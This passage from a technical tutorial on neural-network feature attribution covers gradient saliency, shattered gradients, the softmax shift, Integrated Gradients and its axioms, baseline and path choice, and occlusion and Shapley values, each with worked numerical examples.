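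*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tests whether gradients predict the effects of larger changes, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five text datasets. Huang and Chan replaced token embeddings with zeros at random, with probabilities based on the attributions, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. When they preferentially kept the tokens with high scores, plain gradients preserved the predictions better than random scores did on both models (0.500 against 0.427, and 0.467 against 0.365). When they preferentially removed those tokens, gradients did better than random scores on one model (0.878 against 0.779) but slightly worse on the other (0.490 against 0.499). These results don't contradict the gradient's definition, because zeroing an embedding is a large step, but they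 suggest that a token's gradient is weak evidence about what would happen without the token.

### Saturation

At x = 2, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous section has a score of 1 but a gradient of 0. Using the gradient as the attribution therefore violates a requirement that Sarpong and Commey list, that a feature that changes the prediction must receive a nonzero attribution.

The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here, since small changes around x = 2 have no effect. The problem arises only when someone reads a zero as "this feature did not matter", and no rule that uses only the local slope can avoid it. Within a linear region the slopes are constant, but the score generally is not. In the example unit, the gradient is (2, 1) at both (1, 1) and (2, 2), but the score exceeds its baseline value by 2 at the first point and by 5 at the second. Any attribution that is constant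 within each region must therefore violate completeness. Srinivas and Fleuret give a more general version of this result, in which the attributions need only determine the score by some formula, not sum to it. They trace the problem to the fact that an affine function of d features has d weights and a constant, while an attribution has only d numbers.

To explain why the score is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, a method must use values of the function away from x = 2. The saliency map is still the right tool for finding which small changes to the current input would alter the score.

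### Shattered gradients

Saliency maps of deep networks often look like noise. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied a related effect in networks with one input, 200 ReLU units per layer and random weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from each input to the next. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so knowing the gradient at one input was almost no help in predicting the gradient at the next.

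Their explanation uses the sum over paths. With random weights, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through paths that are active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the units in every layer and that a quarter of the units in each layer are on for both inputs, so half of the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second. A path through L layers that is active for the first input is therefore active for the second with probability 1/2^L. The correlation between the gradients is also 1/2^L, which is about 6 × 10^-8 for 24 layers.

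Skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output, slow this decay because the direct route is open for every input. The correlation after L layers becomes (3/4)^L, or about 0.001 for 24 layers. If the network also uses batch normalisation, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L and is still about 0.1 after 100 layers.

These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) later studied trained image classifiers in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They measured how grainy each gradient map was by its average spatial frequency. Depth had little effect on the fine-grained part of the maps, but batch normalisation strongly increased it, so depth alone is a poor explanation for noisy maps. This finding is compatible with the earlier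 theorem, which compares gradients at different inputs rather than at neighbouring pixels within one map.

Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute much of the graininess to the sharp transitions of the ReLU. When they trained otherwise identical networks with softplus, the measure fell from 0.390 to 0.202 at the same validation accuracy. With longer training, however, the smoother networks reached lower accuracy. The result didn't hold for a vision transformer, whose maps were slightly less grainy with ReLU than with GELU, a smooth activation function.

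*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) considers it uncertain whether such noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the attribution method. Apart from rounding and the convention for derivatives at kinks, backpropagation returns the exact derivative, so the noise is a property of the function the network computes. It is still uncertain whether these rapid variations in slope matter for the prediction. SmoothGrad smooths them out by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, but the result then describes a neighbourhood of the input rather than the original point.

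The other option is to change the network. Adversarial training fits a network to images that have been altered, within a small limit ε per pixel, to make it fail. For small ε, the worst such alteration moves every pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative, which changes the score by about

ε·(|∂f/∂x_1| + … + |∂f/∂x_d|).

Training against these alterations therefore penalises the sum of absolute derivatives, and such penalties tend to push many entries to zero or close to it. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, make this argument rigorous for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a training objective closely related to adversarial training. As the amount of data and the network width grow and ε shrinks at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that, among the most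 accurate ones possible, minimises the average of this sum plus a measure of complexity. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks, but a ResNet-50's saliency maps are also sparse after adversarial training, whereas they are noisy after ordinary training.

### The softmax shift

The pre-softmax score has the weakness described earlier, because adding the same function g(x) to every class's score changes the gradients but not the probabilities. Suppose the example unit h is the score of class A, and class B has a constant score of 0. Adding −2·x1 to both scores changes the gradient for class A at (1, 1) from (2, 1) to (0, 1). The saliency map for class A at that point now shows no sensitivity to x1, yet the classifier gives the same probabilities as before for every input.

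Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed this on VGG19, an image classifier. They added ten times the sum of the activations in the upper-left corner of the last pooling layer to every class's score. They then applied Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the gradients at a late layer. The maps for a soccer ball, a maze and a dog all moved to the upper-left corner when computed from the pre-softmax scores, but did not change when computed from the probabilities. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero and further training would not remove the term.

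If g can be anything, why ordinary score gradients show recognisable structure is a puzzle. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* proposes that the scores also implicitly model the images. If the exponential of a class's score is proportional to the probability density of images in that class, the score's gradient points towards more typical images of the class. Adding g multiplies all these densities by the same factor e^g(x), which leaves their ratios, and therefore the classification, unchanged. In experiments on small images, the gradients became more structured when training brought the implicit densities closer to the data, and less structured when training moved them further away. On this account, a clear saliency map may reflect what images of the class look like more than what separates that class from the others.

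Two other choices of score remove the ambiguity. One is the difference between two classes' scores, f_A − f_B, in which g cancels. In the example above, its gradient is (2, 1) both before and after the shift. The other is the log-probability of a class c, whose gradient is

∇ log p_c = ∇f_c − (p_1·∇f_1 + … + p_K·∇f_K),

where K is the number of classes. The probabilities sum to 1, so ∇g cancels here too.

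The gradient of the log-probability, however, vanishes as p_c approaches 1. With two classes whose scores differ by 10, it is only about 0.00005 times the gradient of the score difference. All features' derivatives shrink by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change, but with many classes the ranking also depends on which alternatives have the most probability. The score difference doesn't saturate this way, but it requires choosing which alternative to compare with.

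### Curvature and manipulated inputs

Even with a suitable score, two inputs that look the same and score the same can have very different gradients. The function 3·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) is about 6.02 at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.0067), but its gradient is (2, 4) at the first point and (3, 3) at the second. Ranked by gradient, x2 is therefore well above x1 at the first point and tied with it at the second.

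In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images so that their attribution maps would resemble a chosen target map. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog to minimise both the distance between its map and the map for a photograph of a cat, and the change in the network's output. The ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists and so cannot guide the search, so they ran the search with softplus and tested the altered image on the original ReLU network. In tests of six attribution methods on VGG-16, with 100 images for each method, the altered images looked almost the same as the originals and kept their classifications, but their maps closely resembled the targets.

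The geometry behind this starts from the set of inputs that share one score, which forms a surface. The gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient a long way. For a softplus network whose gradient stays away from zero, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ β·C·d(p, q),

where n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, C depends on the weights, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between p and q along the surface. This path can be much longer than the straight line between the two points, so nearly identical images can still have very different maps. For ReLU networks, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the gradient jumps.

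Since the bound is proportional to β, Dombrowski and colleagues suggest replacing the ReLUs with softplus functions with β around 1 when computing the map. This largely restored the original maps and made new manipulations harder, but the resulting map describes the smoothed network rather than the original. At (0, 0), the example unit is off and has gradient (0, 0), while the smoothed unit with β = 1 has gradient (0.54, 0.27).

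Training the network with smooth activations avoids this mismatch, but softplus maps an input of 0 to a positive number, ln(2)/β. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) shows that applying softplus repeatedly, starting from 0, makes the output grow without limit. The paper therefore uses a re-centred version and penalises large values of β during training.

Adversarial training does not reliably solve the problem either. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary and adversarial training on three image datasets. Adversarial training made gradient maps sparser on all three, but it also increased a measure of how much the map changes relative to the network's output (from 11.03 to 13.12 on images of clothing, for example). Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 10 to 26 percentage points. Blurring the network's early feature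 maps during adversarial training lowered the measure to 11.77 on the clothing images, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On all three datasets, the ordinary networks still had the most stable maps by this measure. The 65 participants in a user study nevertheless judged the maps from the networks trained with blurring more trustworthy, which is evidence that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

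## Integrated Gradients: dividing an output along a path from a baseline

The gradient at one input does not determine how far the score has moved from its baseline value, since the slope may have been different on the way. Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, therefore uses the slopes along the whole way. It moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x′ to x, averages each feature's partial derivative over the line, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

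IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt.

In a linear model the derivative is w_i everywhere, so IG_i is w_i·(x_i − x′_i), the contribution derived earlier. For the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. The average slope is 1/2, so the attribution is 2·1/2 = 1, the full rise in the score, whereas the gradient at x = 2 is 0.

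### Proof of completeness

Let g(t) = f(x′ + t·(x − x′)) be the score after a fraction t of the way. By the chain rule,

g′(t) = (x_1 − x′_1)·∂f/∂x_1 + … + (x_d − x′_d)·∂f/∂x_d,

with all derivatives taken at the point x′ + t·(x − x′). The fundamental theorem of calculus states that the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives IG_1 + … + IG_d, so IG satisfies completeness.

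Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough to guarantee completeness. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions that are differentiable at almost every point of the path and Lipschitz, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance moved.

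ReLU networks always meet the first condition but can fail the second. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example max(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The whole path lies on the line x1 = x2, where max has no gradient, so IG is undefined. A program still returns numbers, but they depend on how the network computes the maximum. Under the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives the attributions (0, 1), while ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives (1, 0).

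Near such a kink, IG is well defined but unstable. At (1.001, 1) the whole score goes to x1, and at (1, 1.001) it goes to x2. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, prove that this cannot happen if the gradient is Lipschitz. Moving the input by a distance s then changes IG_i by at most (M + ½·r_i·L)·s, where L is the gradient's Lipschitz constant, M is the largest absolute value of ∂f/∂x_i and r_i is the range of feature i. ReLU networks have no such guarantee, so averaging gradients along a line does not always remove their instability.

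### The example unit

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features of the example unit equal t, and the weighted sum entering the ReLU is 3t − 1. The unit is off until t = 1/3 and on for the remaining two thirds of the path, where its gradient is (2, 1). The average gradient is therefore (4/3, 2/3). Each feature changes by 1, so the attributions are also 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to 2.

Gradient × input gave 2 and 1, with −1 left over for the threshold. IG divides this −1 between the features, taking 2/3 from x1 and 1/3 from x2. The ratio is 2:1 because the gradient of a single unit points in the direction of its weights, and only its length changes along the path. In a network with many units, the direction changes too.

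### Computing the integral

Most implementations approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line. With m = 10 and points at t = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, the example unit is on at seven of the ten points, so the estimated attributions are 1.4 and 0.7, which sum to 2.1 instead of 2. With m = 100, the unit is on at 67 points, and the sum is 2.01.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound for smooth networks. For evenly spaced points, the bound equals the average absolute slope of the integrand divided by 2m, where m is the number of points. In a ReLU network, the integrand is a step function, and each jump adds an error of at most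 the jump's height divided by m. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) shows that smoothing a unit with softplus makes the sum converge faster.

The usual advice is to add points until the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). This check can pass when the individual attributions are wrong. Consider

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1)

with baseline (0, 0) and input (4, 4). A quarter of the way along the line, both ReLUs switch on and the gradient changes from (1, 3) to (3, 1). The exact attributions are 4·(1/4·1 + 3/4·3) = 10 and 4·(1/4·3 + 3/4·1) = 6. A single evaluation at the input gives 12 and 4. Both pairs sum to 16, the correct total, because the errors in the two features cancel.

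Such errors are large in practice. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, compute IG exactly for ReLU networks. They follow the line through the network layer by layer and find every point at which a unit switches. The gradient is constant between switches, so they multiply it by the distance each feature moves over that stretch. The number of switches can grow quickly with depth, but most units never switch along a given line, and the computation often takes seconds for networks with over 60,000 units. On three networks that classify small photographs, the conventional sum had a mean relative error of 25–45%, even with enough points to pass the completeness check. Trapezoidal sums, which average the gradients at neighbouring points, were more accurate with fewer evaluations.

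One can also design the network to make the integral easy to compute. In a network without biases, the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to x, because scaling the input by a positive number does not change which units are on. With a zero baseline, IG then equals gradient × input and needs only one gradient. *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) allows any baseline but requires the score to be a polynomial in the features. Its network for graph data replaces each ReLU with z + θ·z², where θ is learned. Each block can double the degree, so after L blocks the score has degree at most 2^L, and its derivative along the line has degree at most 2^L − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule for choosing evaluation points and weights, integrates polynomials of degree up to 2m −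 1 exactly with m points, so 2^(L−1) points are enough.

With four blocks, eight points reduced the completeness error to rounding error. On five datasets, the polynomial networks were at most 0.9 percentage points less accurate than standard ones, and on one they were slightly more accurate. However, the number of points doubles with each block, so twelve blocks would need 2,048. The guarantee also excludes ReLUs, ordinary normalisation and the softmax in attention layers, so it does not cover current language models.

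### The axioms

The choice of this integral needs justification even when the integral is computed exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues found that experiments could not separate an attribution method's faults from the model's faults or from the effects of unnatural test inputs, so they turned to axioms, properties that any good attribution should have.

Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. The gradient violates this requirement at saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues treat sensitivity as a consequence of completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues note that a complete method could still assign the change in score to a feature that did not change. IG cannot do this, because it multiplies each feature's averaged gradient by x_i − x′_i, which is zero for an unchanged feature.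 Srinivas and Fleuret reject the axiom's premise, since they credit a saturated score to the biases. A companion axiom, dummy, requires zero attribution for any feature on which the function does not depend.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend implementation invariance by arguing that when two sets of weights give the same function, training may reach either one for incidental reasons, which should not affect the explanation. IG satisfies the axiom wherever it is defined, since it uses only the function's derivatives. But the axiom also prevents an attribution from reflecting how a network computes its output. Armenta's two networks for 3x must receive identical attributions even though their hidden units contribute different amounts. The axiom therefore suits someone who wants to know how the output depends on the input rather than the mechanism that produces it.

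Completeness means that the attributions are in the same unit as the score and add up to its change from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this especially useful when the score itself matters, as with an insurance premium. Completeness does not restrict how a method divides the total. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide each small change in the score among the inputs using weights that sum to 1, so all of them are complete. One of these methods, Important Direction Gradient Integration, uses weights proportional to the squared derivatives. For the example unit, these weights are 4/5 and 1/5, so the attributions are 1.6 and 0.4, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3.

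Linearity requires the attribution of a·f + b·g to be a times the attribution of f plus b times that of g. The attribution of the difference between two classes' scores is therefore the difference between their attributions. The attributions of the class probabilities can't be obtained from those of the scores in this way, because the softmax is not a weighted sum of the scores.

The symmetry axiom applies to two features that can be swapped without ever changing the function's output. If they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must receive equal attributions. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the function x1·x2, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). Integrating along a curve between these points gives x1 the area under the curve and x2 the area above it, so a curve below the diagonal gives x2 the larger share. The straight line gives each feature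 1/2. They object that the axiom applies only when the two features' values are equal, so it leaves most inputs unconstrained.

### Origins in cost sharing

The integral comes from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 work on games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. According to *Potential, Consistency, and Cost Allocation Prices*, Billera, Heath and Raanan turned this theory into a method for setting prices. If f(x) is the cost of producing the quantities x_1, …, x_d together, each product's price is its marginal cost averaged as production rises from zero to x with all quantities in fixed proportion. Product i's price times its quantity is IG_i with a zero baseline, so by completeness the prices recover the total cost.

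Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. A path method takes a path γ(t) from the baseline to the input and assigns feature i the integral of ∂f/∂x_i(γ(t))·γ_i′(t). The proof of completeness above works for any such path, and IG uses the straight one.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) was an earlier attempt to apply cost sharing to attribution. It finds that five axioms determine a single method when the function is the sum of a multilinear function (one that is linear in each variable separately) and an additive function, but not outside this class.

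### Which axioms single out IG

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG's uniqueness in two steps, both of which turned out to have gaps. They first cited Friedman for the claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then argued that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

Lundstrom and colleagues show that Friedman's theorem does not transfer to neural networks. The theorem assumes that the cost is zero when all demands are zero, has continuous derivatives, and never falls when a demand rises. It also assumes that nobody's share of the cost is negative. A network's score can fall when a feature rises, so negative attributions must be allowed. Allowing them also admits paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem excludes.

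In the example unit, going along the edges of the unit square from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) raises the score by 1 on each edge, so the attributions are (1, 1). Now suppose the path first makes a full lap of the square in the same direction. During the lap, x1's attribution rises by 1 on the first edge and falls by 2 on the third, while x2's rises by 1 on the second and doesn't change on the fourth. Each lap therefore changes the attributions by (−1, +1), so one lap gives (0, 2) and two laps give (−1, 3). A method that always used the two-lap path would satisfy all four axioms, yet it would give x1 a negative attribution even though raising x1 never lowers the score.

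Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that if the score never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no attribution may be negative. They prove that, for functions with continuous derivatives, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom if and only if it is a weighted average of path methods whose paths never double back. The proof adds a steep enough linear function to f that the sum never falls, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtracts the linear part. The result extends to ReLU networks when the attribution exists and almost none of the paths run along kinks. It is still a conjecture that every method satisfying the other three axioms is an average over paths of some kind.

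This theorem leaves a large family of attribution methods, which includes Shapley values. For the second step, Lerma and Lucas give a path that preserves symmetry but is usually not straight. Its bend disappears exactly when the two features have equal baselines and equal inputs. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), a method intended to reduce noise, also preserves symmetry along a path that is not straight.

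Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the uniqueness claim in four ways, each with its own conditions:

| Approach | Conditions that only IG satisfies |
|---|---|
| One path | a single path that never doubles back; symmetry; affine scale invariance |
| Proportionality | completeness; linearity; non-decreasing positivity; affine scale invariance; proportionality |
| Monotonicity | completeness; linearity; dummy; symmetric monotonicity |
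| Monomials | a fixed division of each monomial; continuity under Taylor approximation |

Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change its attribution. This property completes the symmetry argument. If every feature differs from its baseline, we can choose units in which all baselines are 0 and all inputs are 1. Symmetry then applies to every pair of features, so the path must be straight, and it remains straight when we change the units back.

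If a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value, as when investors share a return according to the amounts they invested. Together with scale invariance, this determines the example unit's attributions without an integral. When the features are rescaled to 2·x1 and x2, the score depends only on their sum. Their values at the input are 2 and 1, so the total attribution of 2 must be divided in the ratio 2:1, which gives 4/3 and 2/3. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

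Symmetric monotonicity is a condition on attributions per unit of change, IG_i/(x_i − x′_i). If one function's derivative with respect to feature i is nowhere larger than another function's derivative with respect to feature j, then the first function's attribution per unit to i must be no larger than the second's to j. For ReLU networks, the theorem requires either a version of this condition that allows for kinks or the additional condition of non-decreasing positivity.

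The last approach starts with products of powers of the features' differences from the baseline, and gives each feature a share of the product proportional to its exponent. Functions with convergent Taylor series are limits of sums of such products, so continuity determines their attributions. ReLU networks have no such series at their kinks, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that if every ReLU is replaced with a softplus, the attributions converge to the ReLU network's IG attributions as the softplus gets sharper, unless the path runs along a kink.

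All four theorems depend on their axioms, so they give no reason to prefer IG if one rejects proportionality or the division of monomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, because no cost-sharing method has all the properties one might want. They suggest using the less common axioms to judge when IG is suitable.

### The conflict with constancy on linear regions

IG can give different attributions to points where the network is the same affine function. Srinivas and Fleuret use a function that equals x1 + 3·x2 when both features are at most 1, 3·x1 + x2 when both are above 1, and 0 elsewhere. The points (4, 4), (2, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) all lie where the function is 3·x1 + x2, but with a baseline of (0, 0), IG assigns them (10, 6), (4, 4) and (2.5, 3.5). Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive: x1 ranks first, then ties with x2, then ranks second, even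 though the function is three times as sensitive to x1 as to x2 at all three points.

The proof that no saliency map can avoid the problem in general starts from the fact that a map has d numbers, while a region's weights w and constant b together have d + 1. If the map depends only on w and b, two different affine functions must therefore share a map. A formula that recovers the score from the map and the input would then give both functions the same score throughout the region, so the functions would be identical, which is a contradiction. For instance, 2·x1 + x2 − 1 and 2·x1 + x2 have the same gradient, but their scores at (1, 1) are 2 and 3.

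The counting step requires the map to vary continuously with w and b. Otherwise a contrived rule could encode d + 1 numbers in d numbers by interleaving their digits. A similar argument applies to maps that recover f(x) − f(x′), except when the network has no biases or the two points lie in the same linear region, because the constants then do not affect the difference. Full-gradients avoid the conflict by keeping a separate number for every bias.

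The result does not show that the attributions in the example are wrong. The function used above to test numerical integration, x1 + 3·x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 1), has the same two pieces. Its features act independently, so there is no joint contribution to divide between them. The feature x1 contributes x1 + 2·ReLU(x1 − 1), which is 10, 4 and 2.5 at the three points, exactly the IG values. The gradient (3, 1) is equally correct as a measure of sensitivity. Srinivas and Fleuret show that no single list of numbers can always measure both contribution and sensitivity.

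### Choosing the baseline

IG explains why the score is f(x) rather than f(x′), so a different baseline changes the question. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts it as an advantage that the baseline makes the question explicit. For the example unit at (1, 1), four baselines give four different attributions:

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
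|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but the first two rows both satisfy this. They add that the baseline should contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change could score zero for "elephant", but if it were the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope. For text they use the zero vector, which is not the embedding of any actual token. They argue that this is justified because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

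Integrated Gradients always assigns zero attribution to a feature that equals its baseline value. As Lundstrom and colleagues note, the black pixels of a blackbird therefore receive zero attribution with a black baseline, even if the network relies on them. One remedy is to average the attributions from a black baseline and a white baseline.

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, instead average IG over baselines drawn from the training data. The method estimates this average by repeatedly drawing a baseline x′ and a position t between 0 and 1, then averaging the values of (x_i − x′_i)·∂f/∂x_i at x′ + t·(x − x′). Lundstrom and colleagues show that the attributions sum to the score at the input minus the average score over the baselines. If the four corners of the unit square are equally likely baselines, the example unit's attributions are 5/6 and 5/12. Their sum is 5/4, which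 is the input's score of 2 minus the average corner score of 3/4. Using the average corner, (1/2, 1/2), as a single baseline gives 1 and 1/2, so averaging IG over several baselines is not the same as computing IG from their average.

Using a distribution of baselines removes the dependence on one arbitrary reference, but someone must still choose the distribution, and the method needs many evaluations. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) reduces the computation by sampling the baselines along a single path.

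### Choosing the path

Even with a sensible baseline, the points between it and the input may be unlike anything in the training data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that a line between two physically possible states can pass through impossible ones, where the network's sensitivities may be unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey observe that training does not constrain the gradients there. Checking completeness cannot detect this problem, because completeness holds however the network behaves along the path.

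*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys alternatives to the straight line. One path gradually removes blur from the image, and others use a generative model to stay close to realistic images. Guided Integrated Gradients moves the features with small gradients first, to avoid steep stretches that add noise, so its path depends on the network being explained. The sum of two networks can have a different path from either one, so linearity is no longer guaranteed, and the uniqueness theorems above do not cover the method.

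*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, October 2026) uses the freedom to choose the path to represent causal relationships among the features. In its main application, the features are the activities of genes, some of which regulate others. The input still moves along the straight line, but the method splits each feature's movement into a part predicted from its causes and a remainder. The feature receives direct attribution for the remainder, and its causes receive indirect attribution for the predicted part.

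Suppose the score is x2, and x2 equals 2·x1 plus a remainder. From the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 3), IG gives (0, 3). The causal method gives (2, 1), because x1 predicts 2 of the 3 units of x2. The total is still 3, but the attributions violate the dummy axiom, since x1 receives 2 although the network does not use it. Michiels and colleagues accept this because they want to find the genes that drive a biological response.

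On synthetic data with known causal effects, the method ranked features about as accurately as causal Shapley values and reduced runtimes from hours to minutes. The user must supply the causal graph and fit a model that predicts each feature from its causes. The attributions therefore depend on that graph and model as well as on the network, so a large value for a gene does not show that the network uses it.

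## Occlusion and Shapley values: removing features from the input

Integrated Gradients relies on the network's slopes at points between the baseline and the input. Occlusion skips those points and compares the score with and without a feature. Write x[i → a] for the input x with feature i set to the value a and all other features unchanged. The attribution is then

occlusion_i = f(x) − f(x[i → x′_i]).

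Occlusion applies the removal effect from the linear model to an arbitrary function. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* that this is a special case of the individual causal effect, the change in one individual's outcome when someone intervenes on one cause. Here the individual is the input and the outcome is the score. Occlusion needs no derivatives, so it also works for models such as decision trees, whose output is flat almost everywhere. Activation patching applies the same idea to activations inside a network.

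### Occlusion as an average slope

Only one coordinate changes, so the fundamental theorem of calculus for one variable gives

occlusion_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(x[i → x′_i + t·(x_i − x′_i)]) dt.

The occlusion score is therefore the feature's change times the average derivative of the output with respect to that feature, as in Integrated Gradients, but averaged over a different line. Integrated Gradients moves all features together, while occlusion moves only feature i and keeps the others at their input values. The two methods coincide for a function of one feature. If no ReLU switches along the occlusion line, the derivative is constant, and occlusion equals the gradient times the feature's change.

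The example unit at (1, 1) is such a case, so its occlusion attributions are (2, 1), the same as gradient × input. They sum to 3, which is more than the score's rise of 2 from the baseline.

The sum of the attributions can also be too small. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), removing either feature leaves the score at 1, so both attributions are 0, even though removing both features lowers the score to 0. When two features carry the same evidence, occlusion can give each of them zero even if the score depends entirely on the pair.

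### The Shapley value

In both examples, a feature's effect depends on which other features are present, and occlusion measures it only when all of them are. A value function v(S) extends the measurement to every other case by giving the score when only the features in the set S count as present. The simplest choice sets the absent features to their baseline values. For the example unit,

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0, v({1, 2}) = 2.

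Deng and colleagues write a whole family of removal methods as weighted sums of the differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over sets S that do not contain i. Occlusion puts all the weight on the set of all other features. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game, spreads the weight over all the sets. Start with no features and add them one at a time in some order. Each feature changes the score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all d! orders:

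φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to order the features in S and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to order those after i.

The example unit has two orders:

| Order | Change from x1 | Change from x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, then x1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 3/2 | 1/2 |

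The attributions (3/2, 1/2) sum to 2, as completeness requires. Shapley values always satisfy completeness because the changes within any one order add up to v of all features minus v(∅), and averaging over orders preserves that sum. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), whichever feature is added first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each Shapley value is 1/2.

### The axioms and what they apply to

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, which we can state in terms of v:

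- Completeness: the attributions sum to v of all features minus v(∅).
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v when it is added gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that change v by the same amount whenever either is added to a set containing neither get equal attributions.
- Linearity: the attribution of a weighted sum of value functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions.

The proof uses simple value functions that equal 1 when every feature in a particular set T is present and 0 otherwise. For such a function, the axioms require that features outside T get zero and those in T share the 1 equally. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of these simple functions, so linearity determines its attributions too. The example unit's v is the function for T = {1} plus the function for T = {1, 2}. The first gives 1 to x1, and the second, an interaction, gives 1/2 to each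 feature.

Integrated Gradients satisfies axioms with the same names but gives the example unit (4/3, 2/3). The results are compatible because Shapley's axioms concern v, while those for Integrated Gradients concern f. With a fixed baseline, v contains only the scores at the corners of the box between the baseline and the input. The function x1 + x1·x2 has the same corner scores as the example unit, so it has the same Shapley values. But its Integrated Gradients attributions are (3/2, 1/2) because its slopes between the corners are different.

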